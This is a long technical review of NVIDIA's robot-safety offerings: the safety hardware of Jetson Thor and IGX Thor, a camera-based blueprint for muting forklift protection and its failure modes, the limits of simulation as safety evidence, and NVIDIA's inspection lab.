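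Some of the safety hardware is nevertheless present on Jetson Thor. In *Linux control path for FSI_CANx_STBY control on AGX Thor* (conan7963), a developer asked whether Linux could control certain pins on the Functional Safety Island. A reply confirmed that two of the island's connections for CAN, a network that links controllers and motors, are on by default in the developer kit. A company can therefore send motor commands through the island's ports even without a supported way to use the island for protection.

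The technical brief for Jetson Thor is also easy to misread. The safety chapter of *NVIDIA Jetson Thor Series* (Pathak, 2025) begins with IGX Thor but then moves to "Thor's design", which it says includes a second AI model that checks the output of the first. If the two disagree, the system slows the robot, stops it or switches it to remote control. A reader who has bought a Jetson module could assume that it includes this system.

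NVIDIA made the same distinction between Jetson and IGX in the previous generation. According to a reply in the forum thread *Function Safety*, commercial Jetson AGX Orin modules did not have functional safety enabled, and NVIDIA would offer it on IGX. NVIDIA once sold Jetson customers a package of error diagnostics, but its *Jetson Safety Extension* page now lists the package as discontinued and directs readers to IGX.

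| | Jetson Thor | IGX Thor |
|---|---|---|
| Functional-safety support from NVIDIA | No | Yes |
| Functional Safety Island | Hardware present, not supported for safety | Supported |
| Safety microcontroller | Not on the module | On the T7000 board and in the developer kits, but not on the T5000 module |
| Safety manual and failure analysis | Not offered for functional safety | Available |
| Ordinary data sheet and design guide | Available | Available |

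IGX customers can also end up without the microcontroller. The NVIDIA IGX Thor Developer Kit Mini combines a T5000 module with a board that carries the microcontroller. A company that develops on the kit and then puts the module on its own board will lose the microcontroller unless it adds one.

Jetson Thor customers get tools that make a robot's timing more predictable. They can split the graphics processor into two parts, for example four of its ten processing clusters in one and six in the other. Pathak presented this feature in August 2025, and NVIDIA added support for it in a later software release, JetPack 7.2, according to its *Deploy Agentic-Ready AI at the Edge with Memory Efficiency*. The system software also has a real-time kernel, which lets an urgent task interrupt a less urgent one. These tools reduce delays, but both parts of the processor are on the same chip, so a voltage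 fault could stop them together.

In July 2026 NVIDIA introduced more Thor-based modules. *Nvidia unveils Thor-based modules for robots and edge AI* (Hsiao, 2026) linked the launch to demand for compact hardware that can run large AI models on board. This does not show that NVIDIA has added safety support, and its Jetson safety page makes no exception for newer modules. A buyer should ask NVIDIA whether a safety manual exists for the exact module.

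### A checklist for a small company

Suppose a company with twelve employees is building a humanoid to carry plastic crates from a conveyor to shelves in a warehouse where people also work. The company has fine-tuned GR00T N1.7 on its own crates and fitted the robot with a Jetson Thor module. The table compares the safety work the company still has to do with the help in the N1.7 model card and the Jetson Thor brief.

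| Safety task | Help in the documents | Work for the company |
|---|---|---|
| List the ways the robot could injure someone | None for a particular robot | The whole analysis |
| Set the required reliability of each safety function | A reference to an application note for IGX Thor | All of it |
| Limit speed and force | No limits given | Choose the limits and enforce them outside GR00T |
| Stop before reaching a person | One response time per setup | Choose sensors, find the worst-case delay and test the brakes |
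| Detect computer faults | A description for IGX Thor | Add separate monitoring or change computers |
| Prevent delays from other programs | Processor partitions and a real-time kernel | Configure them and test under full load |
| Protect the software from tampering | Secure startup, disk encryption and secure updates | Switch these on and manage the keys |
| Test the model in its intended use | General advice on testing | Design and run the tests |
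| Choose a safe state for a robot on two legs | None | Develop and test it |
| Have an outside body assess the robot | None | Prepare the evidence and pay for the assessment |

The documents complete none of these tasks. They help most with delays and tampering, for which NVIDIA supplies working software. For testing and fault monitoring, NVIDIA gives the company only a description, and the monitoring described is for a computer the company hasn't bought. The company must do all of the injury analysis itself, and that analysis determines most of the other work.

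The company could switch to an IGX T5000 module, which fits the same carrier board. It would gain a supported safety island and a safety manual, but it would have to redesign the board to add a microcontroller. It could instead keep Jetson Thor for GR00T and buy a certified safety controller that reads a laser scanner and cuts power to the motors. No protective action would then depend on Jetson Thor, so its lack of safety support would matter much less.

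For a humanoid on wheels, the separate controller is probably the quicker solution. A two-legged robot has to keep its balance to be safe, so its balance software becomes part of a safety function. Running that software on Jetson Thor brings back the problem of missing safety support.

### Who should do the remaining work

NVIDIA has good reasons to leave the safety of the finished robot to its maker. NVIDIA doesn't know which robot a customer is building, and the same GR00T model might move a small arm behind a fence or a humanoid in a hospital corridor. A force limit low enough for the corridor could prevent the arm from pressing two parts together. Engineers can also verify a limit in a motor drive much more easily than one inside a learned model.

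In the N1.7 card, NVIDIA calls trustworthy AI "a shared responsibility" and recommends the V-model, in which engineers test each part against its specification and then the complete system against its requirements. It recommends using data from the intended use for this work. The advice is sound, but most useful to companies that already employ someone who knows how to follow it.

In the forum thread *Safety conformant guidlines*, a developer with an IGX Orin, an older computer from NVIDIA's industrial line, asked whether the ordinary Ubuntu operating system was "sufficient for a proper safety setup". One question cannot show how common such uncertainty is. But a start-up that has bought a Jetson module instead of a computer from the industrial line, and has read that GR00T is "factory-floor ready", might not know to ask.

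NVIDIA could do more without taking responsibility for anyone's robot. It could repeat the N1.6 warning at the top of every GR00T model card and publish worst-case response times for Jetson Thor. It could also release GR00T with a sample speed and force limiter for makers to adapt. Makers would still have to choose the limits and prove they work, but an inexperienced company would see from the code that it needs them.

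## Safety from worksite cameras: the reference design and its trailer-loading example

NVIDIA has already published adaptable safety code for another problem, a robot whose own sensors cannot see the people around it. The Halos Outside-In Safety Blueprint connects cameras fixed to a building with software that can slow a robot, stop it or change its protective settings. NVIDIA designed it for places where walls, loads, workers or vehicles block a robot's view. For example, a ceiling camera might see a worker crouching behind the crate a humanoid is carrying. NVIDIA calls this outside-in safety, as opposed to inside-out safety, in which the robot relies on the sensors it carries.

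The main example is automated trailer loading, in which a driverless forklift carries pallets into a truck trailer parked at a warehouse dock.

### Why switch off a forklift's own protection?

A driverless forklift has sensors that slow or stop it when something is close. Inside a trailer, according to NVIDIA, the sensors can mistake the nearby walls and cargo for obstacles, so the forklift crawls or stops. Warehouses would therefore like to mute the protection there, which means switching it off temporarily under defined conditions.

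Factories have long used muting. At the exit of a packing machine, a light curtain stops the machine if someone reaches through its beams, but sensors mute the curtain while a pallet passes. Those sensors only have to recognize a pallet, while the blueprint has the harder task of establishing that nobody is in the trailer or near its entrance. While the forklift's protection is muted, anyone who walks in depends on the cameras, so the decision to mute has to be about as reliable as the protection it switches off.

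### From a camera image to a command

Suppose a worker steps into the loading area while the forklift is in the trailer. In the perception pipeline, a neural network called RT-DETR finds people and forklifts in each video frame. Tracking software follows them from frame to frame and compares their positions with shapes the installer has drawn on the scene, including a zone covering the loading area and a "tripwire" across the trailer's doorway. When the worker enters the zone, the pipeline sends a message.

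The Safety AI Monitor checks the same video for out-of-distribution images and camera faults. During installation, it records each camera's normal brightness, contrast, sharpness, detail and color, and it later compares live images with that record. According to NVIDIA's *Safety AI Monitor (SAIM)*, it can detect a blocked or fogged lens, lost focus, bad exposure and corrupted video. At startup, it treats every camera as untrusted until the camera has delivered a sustained run of healthy images. After that, it reports a change only if the condition lasts, so that a brief glitch doesn't interrupt work. The drawback is that the system keeps relying on a failed camera for a short time.

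The Safety Event Integrator then works out which messages from different cameras describe the same event. It scores each pair for similarity in time, place and attributes such as object type. The standard weights in NVIDIA's *SEI Configuration* are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the integrator merges two messages that score at least 0.4. If two cameras report the worker 50 milliseconds apart, the similarity in time is close to zero, because the standard tolerance is 10 milliseconds. But if the places match at 0.9 and the attributes match fully, the total is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.56, so the integrator still merges the messages. It also marks messages more than one second old as stale, and the next program ignores them.

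That program is the Safety Decision Maker, a finite state machine. It is always in one of a fixed set of states, and defined events move it from one to another. When it receives the message about the worker, it sends the forklift a command to turn its protection back on.

On IGX Thor, the decision maker can run on the isolated Functional Safety Island. NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide* also describes running it on the main processors or an ordinary server, without that isolation. The detector and the integrator always run outside the island. If they don't report the worker, the decision maker will make the wrong decision even when it runs correctly on the island.

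### When the forklift's protection is on

The decision maker tracks whether the forklift is in the trailer, how many people are in the trailer, and whether anyone is in the loading area. The table applies the rules in NVIDIA's *Integration Guide*.

| Situation | Onboard protection | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forklift outside the trailer | On | Its sensors work normally there |
| Forklift inside, nobody in the trailer or loading area | Muted | Every condition for muting holds |
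| Forklift inside, a person enters the loading area | On | The area is no longer clear |
| Forklift inside, a person is in the trailer | On | The count of people is above zero |
| One camera becomes untrusted | Depends on the other cameras | The sample code discards that camera's events |
| All cameras become untrusted | Locked on | Nothing can confirm that the area is clear |
| A program fails, or a decision message is missing | Locked on | The commands may be wrong |

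The row for one untrusted camera differs from NVIDIA's launch post, which says that the forklift's protection comes back if a light goes out or steam obscures a camera. The sample code in the two guides locks the protection on only when every safety-relevant camera is untrusted. If only one camera covers the left side of the dock and its lens fogs up while the forklift's protection is muted, the forklift may not respond to a worker who walks in from the left. The decision maker receives each camera's status, so a company adapting the code can add a rule that ends muting when any necessary camera fails. It should do so before using the design near people.

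After the decision maker locks the protection on, it waits for a release request, which it rejects while the fault persists. It cannot check the dock, so NVIDIA tells operators to make sure the forklift and all people are out of the trailer and the loading area before they request a release.

When the program that receives the forklift's commands restarts, it automatically sends a release request, which bypasses this check. If the fault has cleared, the decision maker accepts the request and resets its record of the dock. If the reset sets the count of people to zero while a worker is still in the trailer, the decision maker could mute the forklift the next time it drives in.

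### How far away the cameras must detect a person

ISO 13855, the standard on where to place protective devices, gives the general formula behind the earlier warehouse-robot calculation, where S is the minimum detection distance:

S = K × T + C

K is the person's approach speed, T is the total time from detection until the machine has stopped, and C is an allowance for things like measurement error. The distance the machine itself travels is added to this, as before. The delays below are illustrative, not measurements of NVIDIA's system.

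| Step | Assumed time |
|---|---|
| The camera takes and sends a picture | 0.20 s |
| The detector finds and tracks the person | 0.15 s |
| The integrator and decision maker process the event | 0.10 s |
| The command arrives and the forklift's protection restarts | 0.05 s |
| The forklift brakes to a stop | 1.00 s |
| Total | 1.50 s |

A person walking at 1.6 meters per second covers 2.4 meters in 1.5 seconds. A forklift backing out at 1 meter per second covers 0.5 meters before it brakes and another 0.5 while braking. With 0.3 meters for errors in the cameras' position estimates, the total is 3.7 meters. Since the muted forklift may be just inside the doorway, the edge of the monitored area has to be at least 3.7 meters from the trailer.

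The standard settings allow much longer delays. A message counts as fresh for one second. If its timestamp marks when the camera took the picture, the first two steps could take almost 1 second instead of 0.35, which would raise the distance from 3.7 meters to 5.4. If the integrator gets no response from the decision maker, it waits two seconds before trying again, and a single retry would raise the original 3.7 meters to 8.9.

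NVIDIA suggests shortening the one-second limit to between 200 and 250 milliseconds to reduce delay. But with the times assumed here, every warning would be 350 milliseconds old when it reached the integrator, so the system would ignore them all. A safer design would discard an old "all clear", which may no longer be true, but still act on a late warning that someone has entered, because that warning is still useful.

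These settings are in a text file with nine required entries. If one is missing, the program ignores the whole file and uses built-in values, so an installer who accidentally deletes a line could change the timing of the entire system without noticing.

### How the system could miss a person

The most basic failure is that the detector misses a person. Lerch (2026) points out that object detectors can miss workers without warning, and that checks for unfamiliar images do not directly predict such misses. The Safety AI Monitor has this limitation. A worker in white overalls in front of a white trailer wall hardly changes the picture's brightness or sharpness, so the monitor would probably accept the picture even if the detector had missed the worker. Lerch proposes a different kind of monitor, which the blueprint doesn't include. It compares the detector's internal signals with those of a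 separate, general-purpose vision model and treats a mismatch as a sign of a possible miss.

The monitor can also learn the wrong reference. If the lens is dirty during installation, the monitor treats dirty pictures as normal for that camera. NVIDIA recommends repeating the learning step whenever a camera's mounting or scene changes. Without a learning step, the monitor can use ready-made references from a three-camera loading dock, but these suit other sites less well.

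The design relies mainly on using several cameras to avoid missing people, since a worker hidden from one may be visible to another. This helps with blocked views but much less with detector mistakes, because all the cameras normally feed the same model. Suppose each of three cameras misses 1% of the people who enter. If the misses were independent, all three would miss the same person once in a million entries. If a tenth of the misses had a shared cause, such as unusual clothing, all three would miss the same person about once in a thousand entries. At a dock with 200 entries a day, that would happen about once every five days, although the forklift would not be muted every time. The integrator can also combine separate perception pipelines, so a company could add a different detector to reduce these shared errors.

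A power cut or a failed network switch could disable all the cameras at once. The system handles this better because the monitor reports every camera as untrusted and the decision maker locks the forklift's protection on.

Failures in the perception software are more troublesome. Version 1.3 of the blueprint includes a preview of a program that monitors for them. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, when this program reports a perception pipeline failure, the sample decision makers log incoming events but do not act on them. If the forklift is already muted, a message that someone has entered would have no effect. NVIDIA warns developers not to use this program to trigger a safe state and provides an option to leave it out, but the standard launcher starts it by default.

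A lost message can be just as serious. The sample rules for the loading area use messages based on individual video frames, so the next frame can probably make up for a lost one. Crossing the trailer's doorway produces only one event. Suppose a worker walks through the loading area into the trailer and the crossing message is lost. The forklift's protection comes on while the worker is in the loading area. Once the worker is in the trailer, the loading area is clear and the count of people in the trailer is still zero. The decision maker then mutes the forklift's protection while the forklift and the worker are both in the trailer.

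The blueprint catches some lost messages. Those sent to the decision maker have sequence numbers and checksums, and a gap in the sequence locks the protection on. The safeguards are weaker at either end of the chain. The program that reads the detector's messages silently drops any it cannot interpret. If the forklift doesn't acknowledge a command within three seconds, the decision maker only logs a warning, and NVIDIA says external safety measures are then necessary.

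Heartbeat signals eventually show that a program or connection has stopped working, but with the standard settings, a person could reach the forklift long before then.

| Connection | Approximate time before silence counts as a fault |
|---|---|
| Perception messages to the integrator | 250 seconds |
| Integrator's gateway to the decision maker | 20 seconds |
| Decision maker to the forklift's command receiver | 55 seconds |

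A separate timeout for old decisions may react sooner on the middle connection. NVIDIA's sample commands also set the command receiver's limit to ten times the default, which extends the delay to about nine minutes. NVIDIA recommends that setting only for demonstrations, but a developer who copies the command will get it.

A robot maker could solve much of this problem by having the forklift's safety controller end muting unless it receives a new permission every few tenths of a second. If the connection broke, the protection would return almost immediately. This wouldn't help a person the detector had missed, because the permissions would keep coming.

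### An inspected concept and early-access software

According to NVIDIA, TÜV Rheinland has inspected the trailer-loading example as a "safety concept", a plan that identifies the hazards and explains how the design should control them. An inspector can judge such a plan sound before anyone has tested the finished system at a real dock. The inspection is useful evidence for the general approach, but it does not certify the code that developers download.

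NVIDIA lists the example under "Real-World Applications" on the same page but gives no results from a working warehouse. In its launch post, the company promises higher throughput and more reliable safety coverage without a figure for either. The most useful evidence would be the number of people the cameras missed, the number of false alarms, and the time the forklift saved. In June 2026, Robotics 24/7 reported that FORT Robotics, Inventec, KION and Neurealm were developing applications with the blueprint. This shows commercial interest but doesn't establish that any of them had put it into service.

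Version 1.3 of the software was still in early access, and NVIDIA warned that some features were not for production use. NVIDIA designed and validated the trailer example for a single forklift, according to its *Known Limitations*. If several forklifts enter the same area, the system may not be able to tell which one a command is for. This restriction is significant because a busy warehouse may have several forklifts working at neighboring doors, and muting the wrong one could leave the people around it unprotected.

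NVIDIA originally called the code "open source" in its *Release Notes* for version 1.2.1, as in the launch publicity. In the later edition, NVIDIA describes the same release as source code published under its own license terms and states that publication does not make the code open-source. Developers can still read the code, so outsiders can find weaknesses like the ones above. But a company that wants to sell a product based on the code has to check the license first.

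### Using the cameras with a humanoid

The blueprint also includes a preview for a humanoid, Agility's Digit. The cameras estimate the distance between the robot and the nearest person. Beyond 2 meters, Digit works normally. Between 1 and 2 meters, it receives a command to slow down, and below 1 meter, it receives a command to stop.

These distances are too short for someone walking briskly toward the robot. With the same assumed delays as for the forklift, a command takes 0.5 seconds to arrive, and the sample receiver collects commands for up to another 0.1 seconds before acting. In 0.6 seconds, a person walking at 1.6 meters per second covers 0.96 meters. Someone who triggers the stop command at 1 meter could therefore be 4 centimeters away when the robot begins to stop, even if the robot has not moved toward them. A company can change the distances, but it first has to measure the delays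 at its own site.

If the system measures distance from the middle of the robot's body, a hand that reaches 70 centimeters forward is only 30 centimeters from a person at the 1-meter limit. The designer has to measure from the nearest part of the robot or add the robot's full reach to the limit.

The humanoid example also needs a version of the perception software that merges several cameras into one view from above. That version's messages don't identify which camera detected the person, so when the monitor flags one camera as untrusted, the system cannot discard the events that depend on that camera. The decision maker responds only when all the cameras fail.

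The forklift and humanoid examples differ most when the cameras' commands stop arriving. An unmuted forklift still has its own sensors for protection, whereas the humanoid example depends on the stop command. If no new command arrives, the sample receiver keeps applying the last one. A robot whose last command was to work normally would therefore continue until a heartbeat fault stopped it, which could take most of a minute.

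A humanoid therefore needs to detect people on its own, with the building's cameras added to cover blind corners and hidden workers. NVIDIA presents Digit mainly as an example of inside-out safety, in which onboard sensors and an IGX computer manage the space around the robot. A two-legged robot may fall if it stops abruptly, so the cameras would also have to trigger a slower, controlled stop. Because that stop takes longer, they would have to detect people at a greater distance from the robot.

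## Simulated testing: what it can show about a robot's safety

In a simulator, a company can measure how often a moving forklift's cameras miss a person by repeating the encounter thousands of times, which would be too dangerous with real people. NVIDIA offers robot makers several simulation tools. It designed them mainly for training robots and comparing robot models, and using their results as evidence of safety is much harder.

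### What each tool contributes

Suppose a humanoid carries crates down a warehouse aisle while a worker restocks the shelves. Isaac Sim simulates the aisle, the worker and the robot's camera images.

A physics engine calculates what happens when things move or touch, such as whether the crate slips or how far the robot slides when it brakes. Isaac Lab 3.0 lets developers choose between NVIDIA's older engine, PhysX, and Newton, an open-source engine that NVIDIA (2025) developed with Google DeepMind and Disney Research. Newton can model cables, cloth and hands with many joints. Docca illustrates this with a strawberry that deforms under a robot's grip.

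Isaac Lab can train thousands of virtual robots at once, each in its own copy of a scene. The copies can differ in crate weight, floor friction or light level. In one test of dexterous handling, Isaac Lab 3.0 with Newton trained up to 2.5 times as fast as the previous version with PhysX. That saves developers time, but it doesn't show that the physics is more accurate.

Cosmos is a family of AI models that generate images and video. One of them, Cosmos Transfer, changes the appearance of an existing scene, so a tester could turn one encounter in the aisle into twenty with different lighting. The tester has to check the results. If Cosmos blends the worker's gray overalls into the shelf behind, the test will count a miss against the detector even though the worker is no longer visible. If Cosmos makes the worker stand out more than in a real image, the detector will look better than it is,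 and the tester may not notice.

### Connecting a simulated dock to a real safety computer

Isaac Sim can also stand in for the building's cameras in NVIDIA's trailer-loading design. Engineers call this hardware-in-the-loop testing, because the computer is real and its surroundings are simulated. A complete test would work like this:

1. Isaac Sim moves a virtual worker toward the dock and draws what each camera would record.
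2. A workstation streams these images to the IGX Thor computer, as real cameras would.
3. The software on IGX Thor detects the worker and sends a command to turn the forklift's protection back on.
4. The command goes back to the simulator, where the virtual forklift brakes.
5. The simulator records how far the forklift was from the worker when it stopped.

In its June 2026 post, NVIDIA describes the synthetic camera streams but writes that the resulting signals feed back "into the real system". A company that wants the last two steps must therefore also connect the commands to the simulator. Sending them to a real forklift is useful too, because the forklift can brake in an empty yard for a worker who exists only in the simulator. This tests the brakes and the radio link without endangering anyone.

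The test measures delays on the actual processors, as long as the simulator draws its images on time. Testers can also introduce faults deliberately by blurring a camera, dropping the message that someone has crossed the doorway, or restarting the command receiver while a worker is in the trailer. Such tests could expose many of the weaknesses in the trailer-loading code, because they come from logic and timing, which the simulator doesn't have to imitate.

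The test is less informative about the detector, because a virtual worker may be easier to recognize than a real one seen through a dusty lens. If the detector misses one in 1,000 virtual workers but one in 100 real ones, the real miss rate is ten times the simulated rate.

### Training a robot, scoring it and showing that it is safe

A training simulator can be fairly crude if developers test the robot on real objects afterwards. NVIDIA describes a robot that learned to sweep tangled branches aside by practicing on thousands of computer-generated trees, then worked on real branches without further training. If the virtual branches had been too stiff, the researchers would probably have found out on the first real tree, with little harm done.

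Developers also use simulation to measure how often a robot completes a task. NVIDIA's tool for this is Isaac Lab-Arena, which the paper *Isaac Lab* (2025) presents as a way to set up large tests with less manual work. NVIDIA says the simulation company Lightwheel has used it to create more than 250 tasks. NVIDIA's benchmark *RoboLab* (2026) has 120 tasks in Isaac Sim, but its license excludes commercial use, so a company would need separate permission to use it in product development.

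At the Conference on Robot Learning in Austin in November 2026, NVIDIA introduced further open benchmarks built with partners. Docca presents the conference releases as a way to train robots on complex tasks, test them under changing conditions and learn from their failures. GR00T 2 ranked among the top three models on the RoboLab, RoboCasa365, RoboDojo and MolmoSpaces benchmarks. These rankings help a company choose a model, but they don't measure how often a robot running it would hit someone.

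To show that a robot's remaining risk is acceptable, a company needs a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. It starts from a specific claim, such as that a humanoid will strike a person in an aisle no more than once per million hours.

Developers can add their own measurements to Arena. A company could put virtual workers in the aisle and record the force of every contact and the part of the body the robot touched. This would be an inexpensive way to find dangerous behavior early, but proving that such behavior is rare would take far more testing.

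### Three million hours without a failure

Suppose dangerous failures happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a failure-free test would have only a 5% chance of happening:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A company needs about three million hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a robot fails dangerously no more than once per million hours. *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework* applies the same rule to cars. The table shows how long the tests would take with 100 robots, each working 4,000 hours a year.

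| Highest acceptable failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 100 robots |
|---|---|---|
| One per 20,000 hours, an example target for driver assistance | 60,000 | About 2 months |
| One per million hours, the SIL 2 limit | 3 million | 7.5 years |
| One per 10 million hours, the SIL 3 limit | 30 million | 75 years |
| One per 100 million hours, the strictest fatality target NVIDIA gives for cars | 300 million | 750 years |

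One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the company would need 4.7 million hours to meet the SIL 2 limit. If it retrains the model to fix the problem, it can't simply keep counting hours, because the new version may make new mistakes.

Assessors don't demand such tests for a processor or a brake, because they can calculate its failure rate from the known failure rates of its parts. A learned model has no parts with known failure rates, so its developer has to rely much more on counting failures in tests.

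A separate safety function reduces the amount of testing the model needs. Suppose the model makes a dangerous movement once per 1,000 hours, and an independent scanner and brake fail to stop one such movement in 1,000. Together they allow one dangerous movement per million hours. The company then has to show only that the model's rate is below one per 1,000 hours, which takes about 3,000 failure-free hours, or 30 hours for each of 100 robots. It still needs evidence that the scanner works and that the same situations don't cause both the model and the scanner to fail.

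### What simulated hours leave out

Ten thousand virtual robots running at normal speed would accumulate three million hours in 12.5 days. Detailed simulation can be much slower. *RoboLab* reports 1.4 steps per second for a model that takes about 200 milliseconds to respond. If each step covered a tenth of a second of robot time, one graphics processor would take about 21 million hours to simulate three million hours.

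A company can avoid most of this by simulating only the moments relevant to its safety claim. If people are near the robot 1% of the time, three million working hours contain 30,000 hours of encounters. Topan and colleagues recommend the same approach for cars, selecting intersections from a large set of driving records when the safety claim concerns intersections. But the selection has to match what customers will encounter, which the company can learn only from real workplaces.

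The main difficulty is events that nobody put into the simulation. Suppose that once per 100,000 hours, a worker trips and falls toward the robot, and the robot fails to stop every time because its detector learned from images of upright people. Three million real hours would produce about 30 failures. If the virtual workers never trip, three million simulated hours may produce none, and the formula would give a bound of one failure per million hours when the true rate is ten. That bound applies only to a warehouse where nobody trips, and running the simulator longer would not correct it.

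Engineers can add a person falling to a simulation once they think of it, but they then need to know how often people fall, in which direction, and what they are holding. Repeating one recorded fall a thousand times would not provide a thousand independent tests, because the detector might handle that fall and fail on a slightly different one.

People also respond to robots. A worker might step back, grab the robot to steady it or, after a month without incidents, stop paying attention to it. For cars, Topan and colleagues distinguish replaying a recording, which is enough to find needless braking, from closed-loop simulation, in which other road users react to the car. Testing a humanoid near people usually requires closed-loop simulation with a realistic model of how coworkers behave. Car developers can look for rare events in national crash databases, but makers of a new kind of humanoid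 have much less experience to draw on.

### How closely simulated results match real ones

Researchers have begun to compare simulated and real test results, mostly to find out whether a simulator ranks robot models correctly. They usually report the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when simulated and real scores lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relationship. The correlation can be high even when the simulated failure rate is badly wrong. If three models fail 2%, 4% and 8% of the time in reality but 1%, 2% and 4% of the time in simulation, the correlation is 1, even though the simulated failure rates are half the real ones.

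*SimFoundry* (2026), which builds virtual copies of real scenes, is the comparison most relevant to NVIDIA because it included GR00T models. It also included models from the π family and DreamZero, which predicts future images as GR00T 2 does. The mean correlation between simulated and real results was 0.911. A second measure finds, for each model, the largest real difference in score from another model that the simulator ranked in the wrong order. These differences averaged 0.018, so the ranking errors involved models that performed almost equally well.

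*PolaRiS* (2025) used a single robot, a Franka Panda arm with seven joints and two cameras. It set up six real environments at two institutions, made a virtual copy of each, and ran every model 20 times in each real environment. It reports a strong correlation. But when *SimFoundry* tested the PolaRiS method on its own models and tasks, the mean correlation was more than 0.59 lower than with the SimFoundry method. Its researchers had an interest in their own method doing better, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a simulator that works well in one set of tests can do poorly in another.

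Twenty runs are enough to tell a good model from a poor one, but too few to estimate the risk of rare accidents. A model that succeeds in all 20 could still have a failure rate as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

Simulators can also overestimate a robot's performance. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) tested models on four handling tasks from 20 starting positions each. Simulated and real scores correlated strongly, but the simulated scores were slightly higher. The researchers reasonably consider this acceptable for choosing the better of two models, but in a safety case the same bias would make the robot look safer than it is.

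Soft objects are a harder test of a simulator's physics. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), robots packed toys, routed a rope and pushed a block, with 16 to 27 runs for each saved version of a model. For one toy-packing model, success peaked after 5,000 training steps and fell sharply by 7,000, both in simulation and in reality. For some other models, the simulator reproduced the trend but not the actual success rate. A developer could use the simulator to decide when to stop training, but not to estimate how often the robot fails.

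*RoboWorld* (2026) tested robot models in generated video instead of a conventional simulator. After each movement, a video model generates the next camera image, and the robot model responds to it. When GPT-4o scored the videos, the ranking of eight robot models closely matched their ranking in RoboArena, a real-robot benchmark. The match improved with more trials, which covered more environments and tasks. The comparison took 100 hours of computing on an H100 graphics processor.

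*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) examines how many real trials simulation can replace. The researchers ran 60 trials of a robot picking up various objects, simulated each of them, and added up to 700 further simulations. Real and simulated results had a correlation of 0.72, calculated across individual trials rather than the average scores of different models, and the simulations reduced the number of real trials needed by just over 25%. In a second experiment, with a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was just over 20%.

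Standard statistical theory suggests why the saving is modest. Using simulated results to make an average from real trials more precise can reduce the number of real trials needed by a fraction of at most about r², where r is the correlation between simulated and real results, even with unlimited simulation. For a correlation of 0.72, that is 52%. To cut three million real hours to 3,000, a 99.9% reduction, the correlation would have to be about 0.9995, well above that in any study here.

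All these correlations concern how well robots handle objects, not contact with a person. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) limits its conclusions to tabletop tasks with one fixed robot setup, and calls for much broader tests before anyone generalizes from them. Those conditions are very different from a humanoid walking beside a worker. NVIDIA plans to publish evaluation methods for Arena that its partners have checked against real robots, including methods for robots that move and handle objects at the same time. Those checks would be more useful for safety if some used a crash-test dummy to measure the force of a collision.

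### An evaluation service for cars, but not for robots

NVIDIA does not present its robot simulators as a source of finished safety evidence. In June 2026, it wrote that its Halos Infra tools for robotics were available but "not yet for safety applications". It didn't list the tools, but judging by the name, they are for development and testing and could include the simulators. In November, NVIDIA mentioned "validation" as part of Halos on its robotics safety page but did not name Halos Infra or withdraw the restriction, so the safer assumption for a robot maker is that it still applies.

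NVIDIA gives car makers more help than robot makers through Halos SAFE, which it introduced at its Berlin conference in October 2026. According to Potter, in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push*, it combines simulation, tests with real computers, road trials and monitoring of cars already in use. It covers everything from driver assistance to robotaxis, and regulators can trace each piece of evidence to a specific test. NVIDIA developed the procedures with the testing companies dSpace and IVEX and with TÜV Rheinland.

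The framework that Topan and colleagues describe appears to be Halos SAFE under an earlier name. Its most useful method for robot makers checks the simulator itself. Engineers rerun a recorded real-world drive in simulation, keeping the software and sensor data the same. Any difference between the two runs shows how far the simulator departs from reality. A robot maker could do the same with a recorded stop. If the real humanoid stopped 48 centimeters from a dummy and the virtual one stopped 62 centimeters away, the simulator would overstate the clearance by 14 centimeters, and the maker would have to correct the simulator or add a safety margin.

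Topan and colleagues also warn against accepting a good average safety record without checking who gets hurt. They cite an example from the safety researcher Philip Koopman, in which a self-driving car is safer than human drivers overall but most of its accidents involve pedestrians in high-visibility vests. The example is even more relevant to warehouses, where everyone may be wearing such a vest.

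NVIDIA's *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI* describes Halos SAFE as a service for developers of self-driving vehicles. There is no equivalent service for robots, although the inspection laboratory serves both vehicle and robot makers. Topan and colleagues write that the same rigorous evaluation "will be essential" for robots, but they give no procedure for it.

NVIDIA could adapt much of the software from cars to robots, since recording a test, replaying it and tracing the result to a requirement work similarly for both. The data would be harder to supply. Cars share roads, traffic rules and a long accident record, whereas a humanoid in a warehouse and one in a hospital meet different people, do different work and may have different bodies. Robot makers would have to record how people behave around their machines and share at least the recordings of dangerous encounters. Without those recordings,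 they could not show that NVIDIA's simulator resembles the places where their robots will work.

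## Inspection by NVIDIA's own laboratory

A robot maker that has gathered failure analyses and test results still needs someone else to check them. NVIDIA's Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab offers a first check to companies that build with Halos, before an outside body certifies the finished robot. NVIDIA therefore judges how well its customers have used products it sells them.

### Accreditation, inspection and certification

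Inspection means examining a product, design or process against stated requirements. Certification is a formal declaration by an independent body that a product meets a standard. Accreditation is formal recognition that an organization is competent and impartial enough to inspect, test or certify. The accreditor does not examine the products itself.

Despite its name, NVIDIA's Halos lab is accredited only for inspection. ANAB accredited NVIDIA under ISO/IEC 17020, the inspection standard. Testing and product certification have separate standards. ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2026) for the safety company exida is based on the testing standard, ISO/IEC 17025, and ANAB has accredited UL for functional safety under the product certification standard, ISO/IEC 17065.

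### From a checklist to a certificate

Suppose a company has built a warehouse robot with an IGX T5000 module on its own carrier board. At the opening meeting, NVIDIA gives the company detailed checklists. One item might be whether the safety microcontroller stops the motors when the Thor chip's heartbeat signal disappears. The company answers with circuit diagrams, its failure analysis and records of its own tests.

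NVIDIA then conducts a series of audits. In the first, the inspectors might notice that the company tested a missing heartbeat but not a late one. NVIDIA ends every audit with a written list of such open points. The company can then run the missing test or change the design, and bring the new evidence to the next audit. After the last audit, NVIDIA issues an inspection report and, if the product passes, an inspection certificate.

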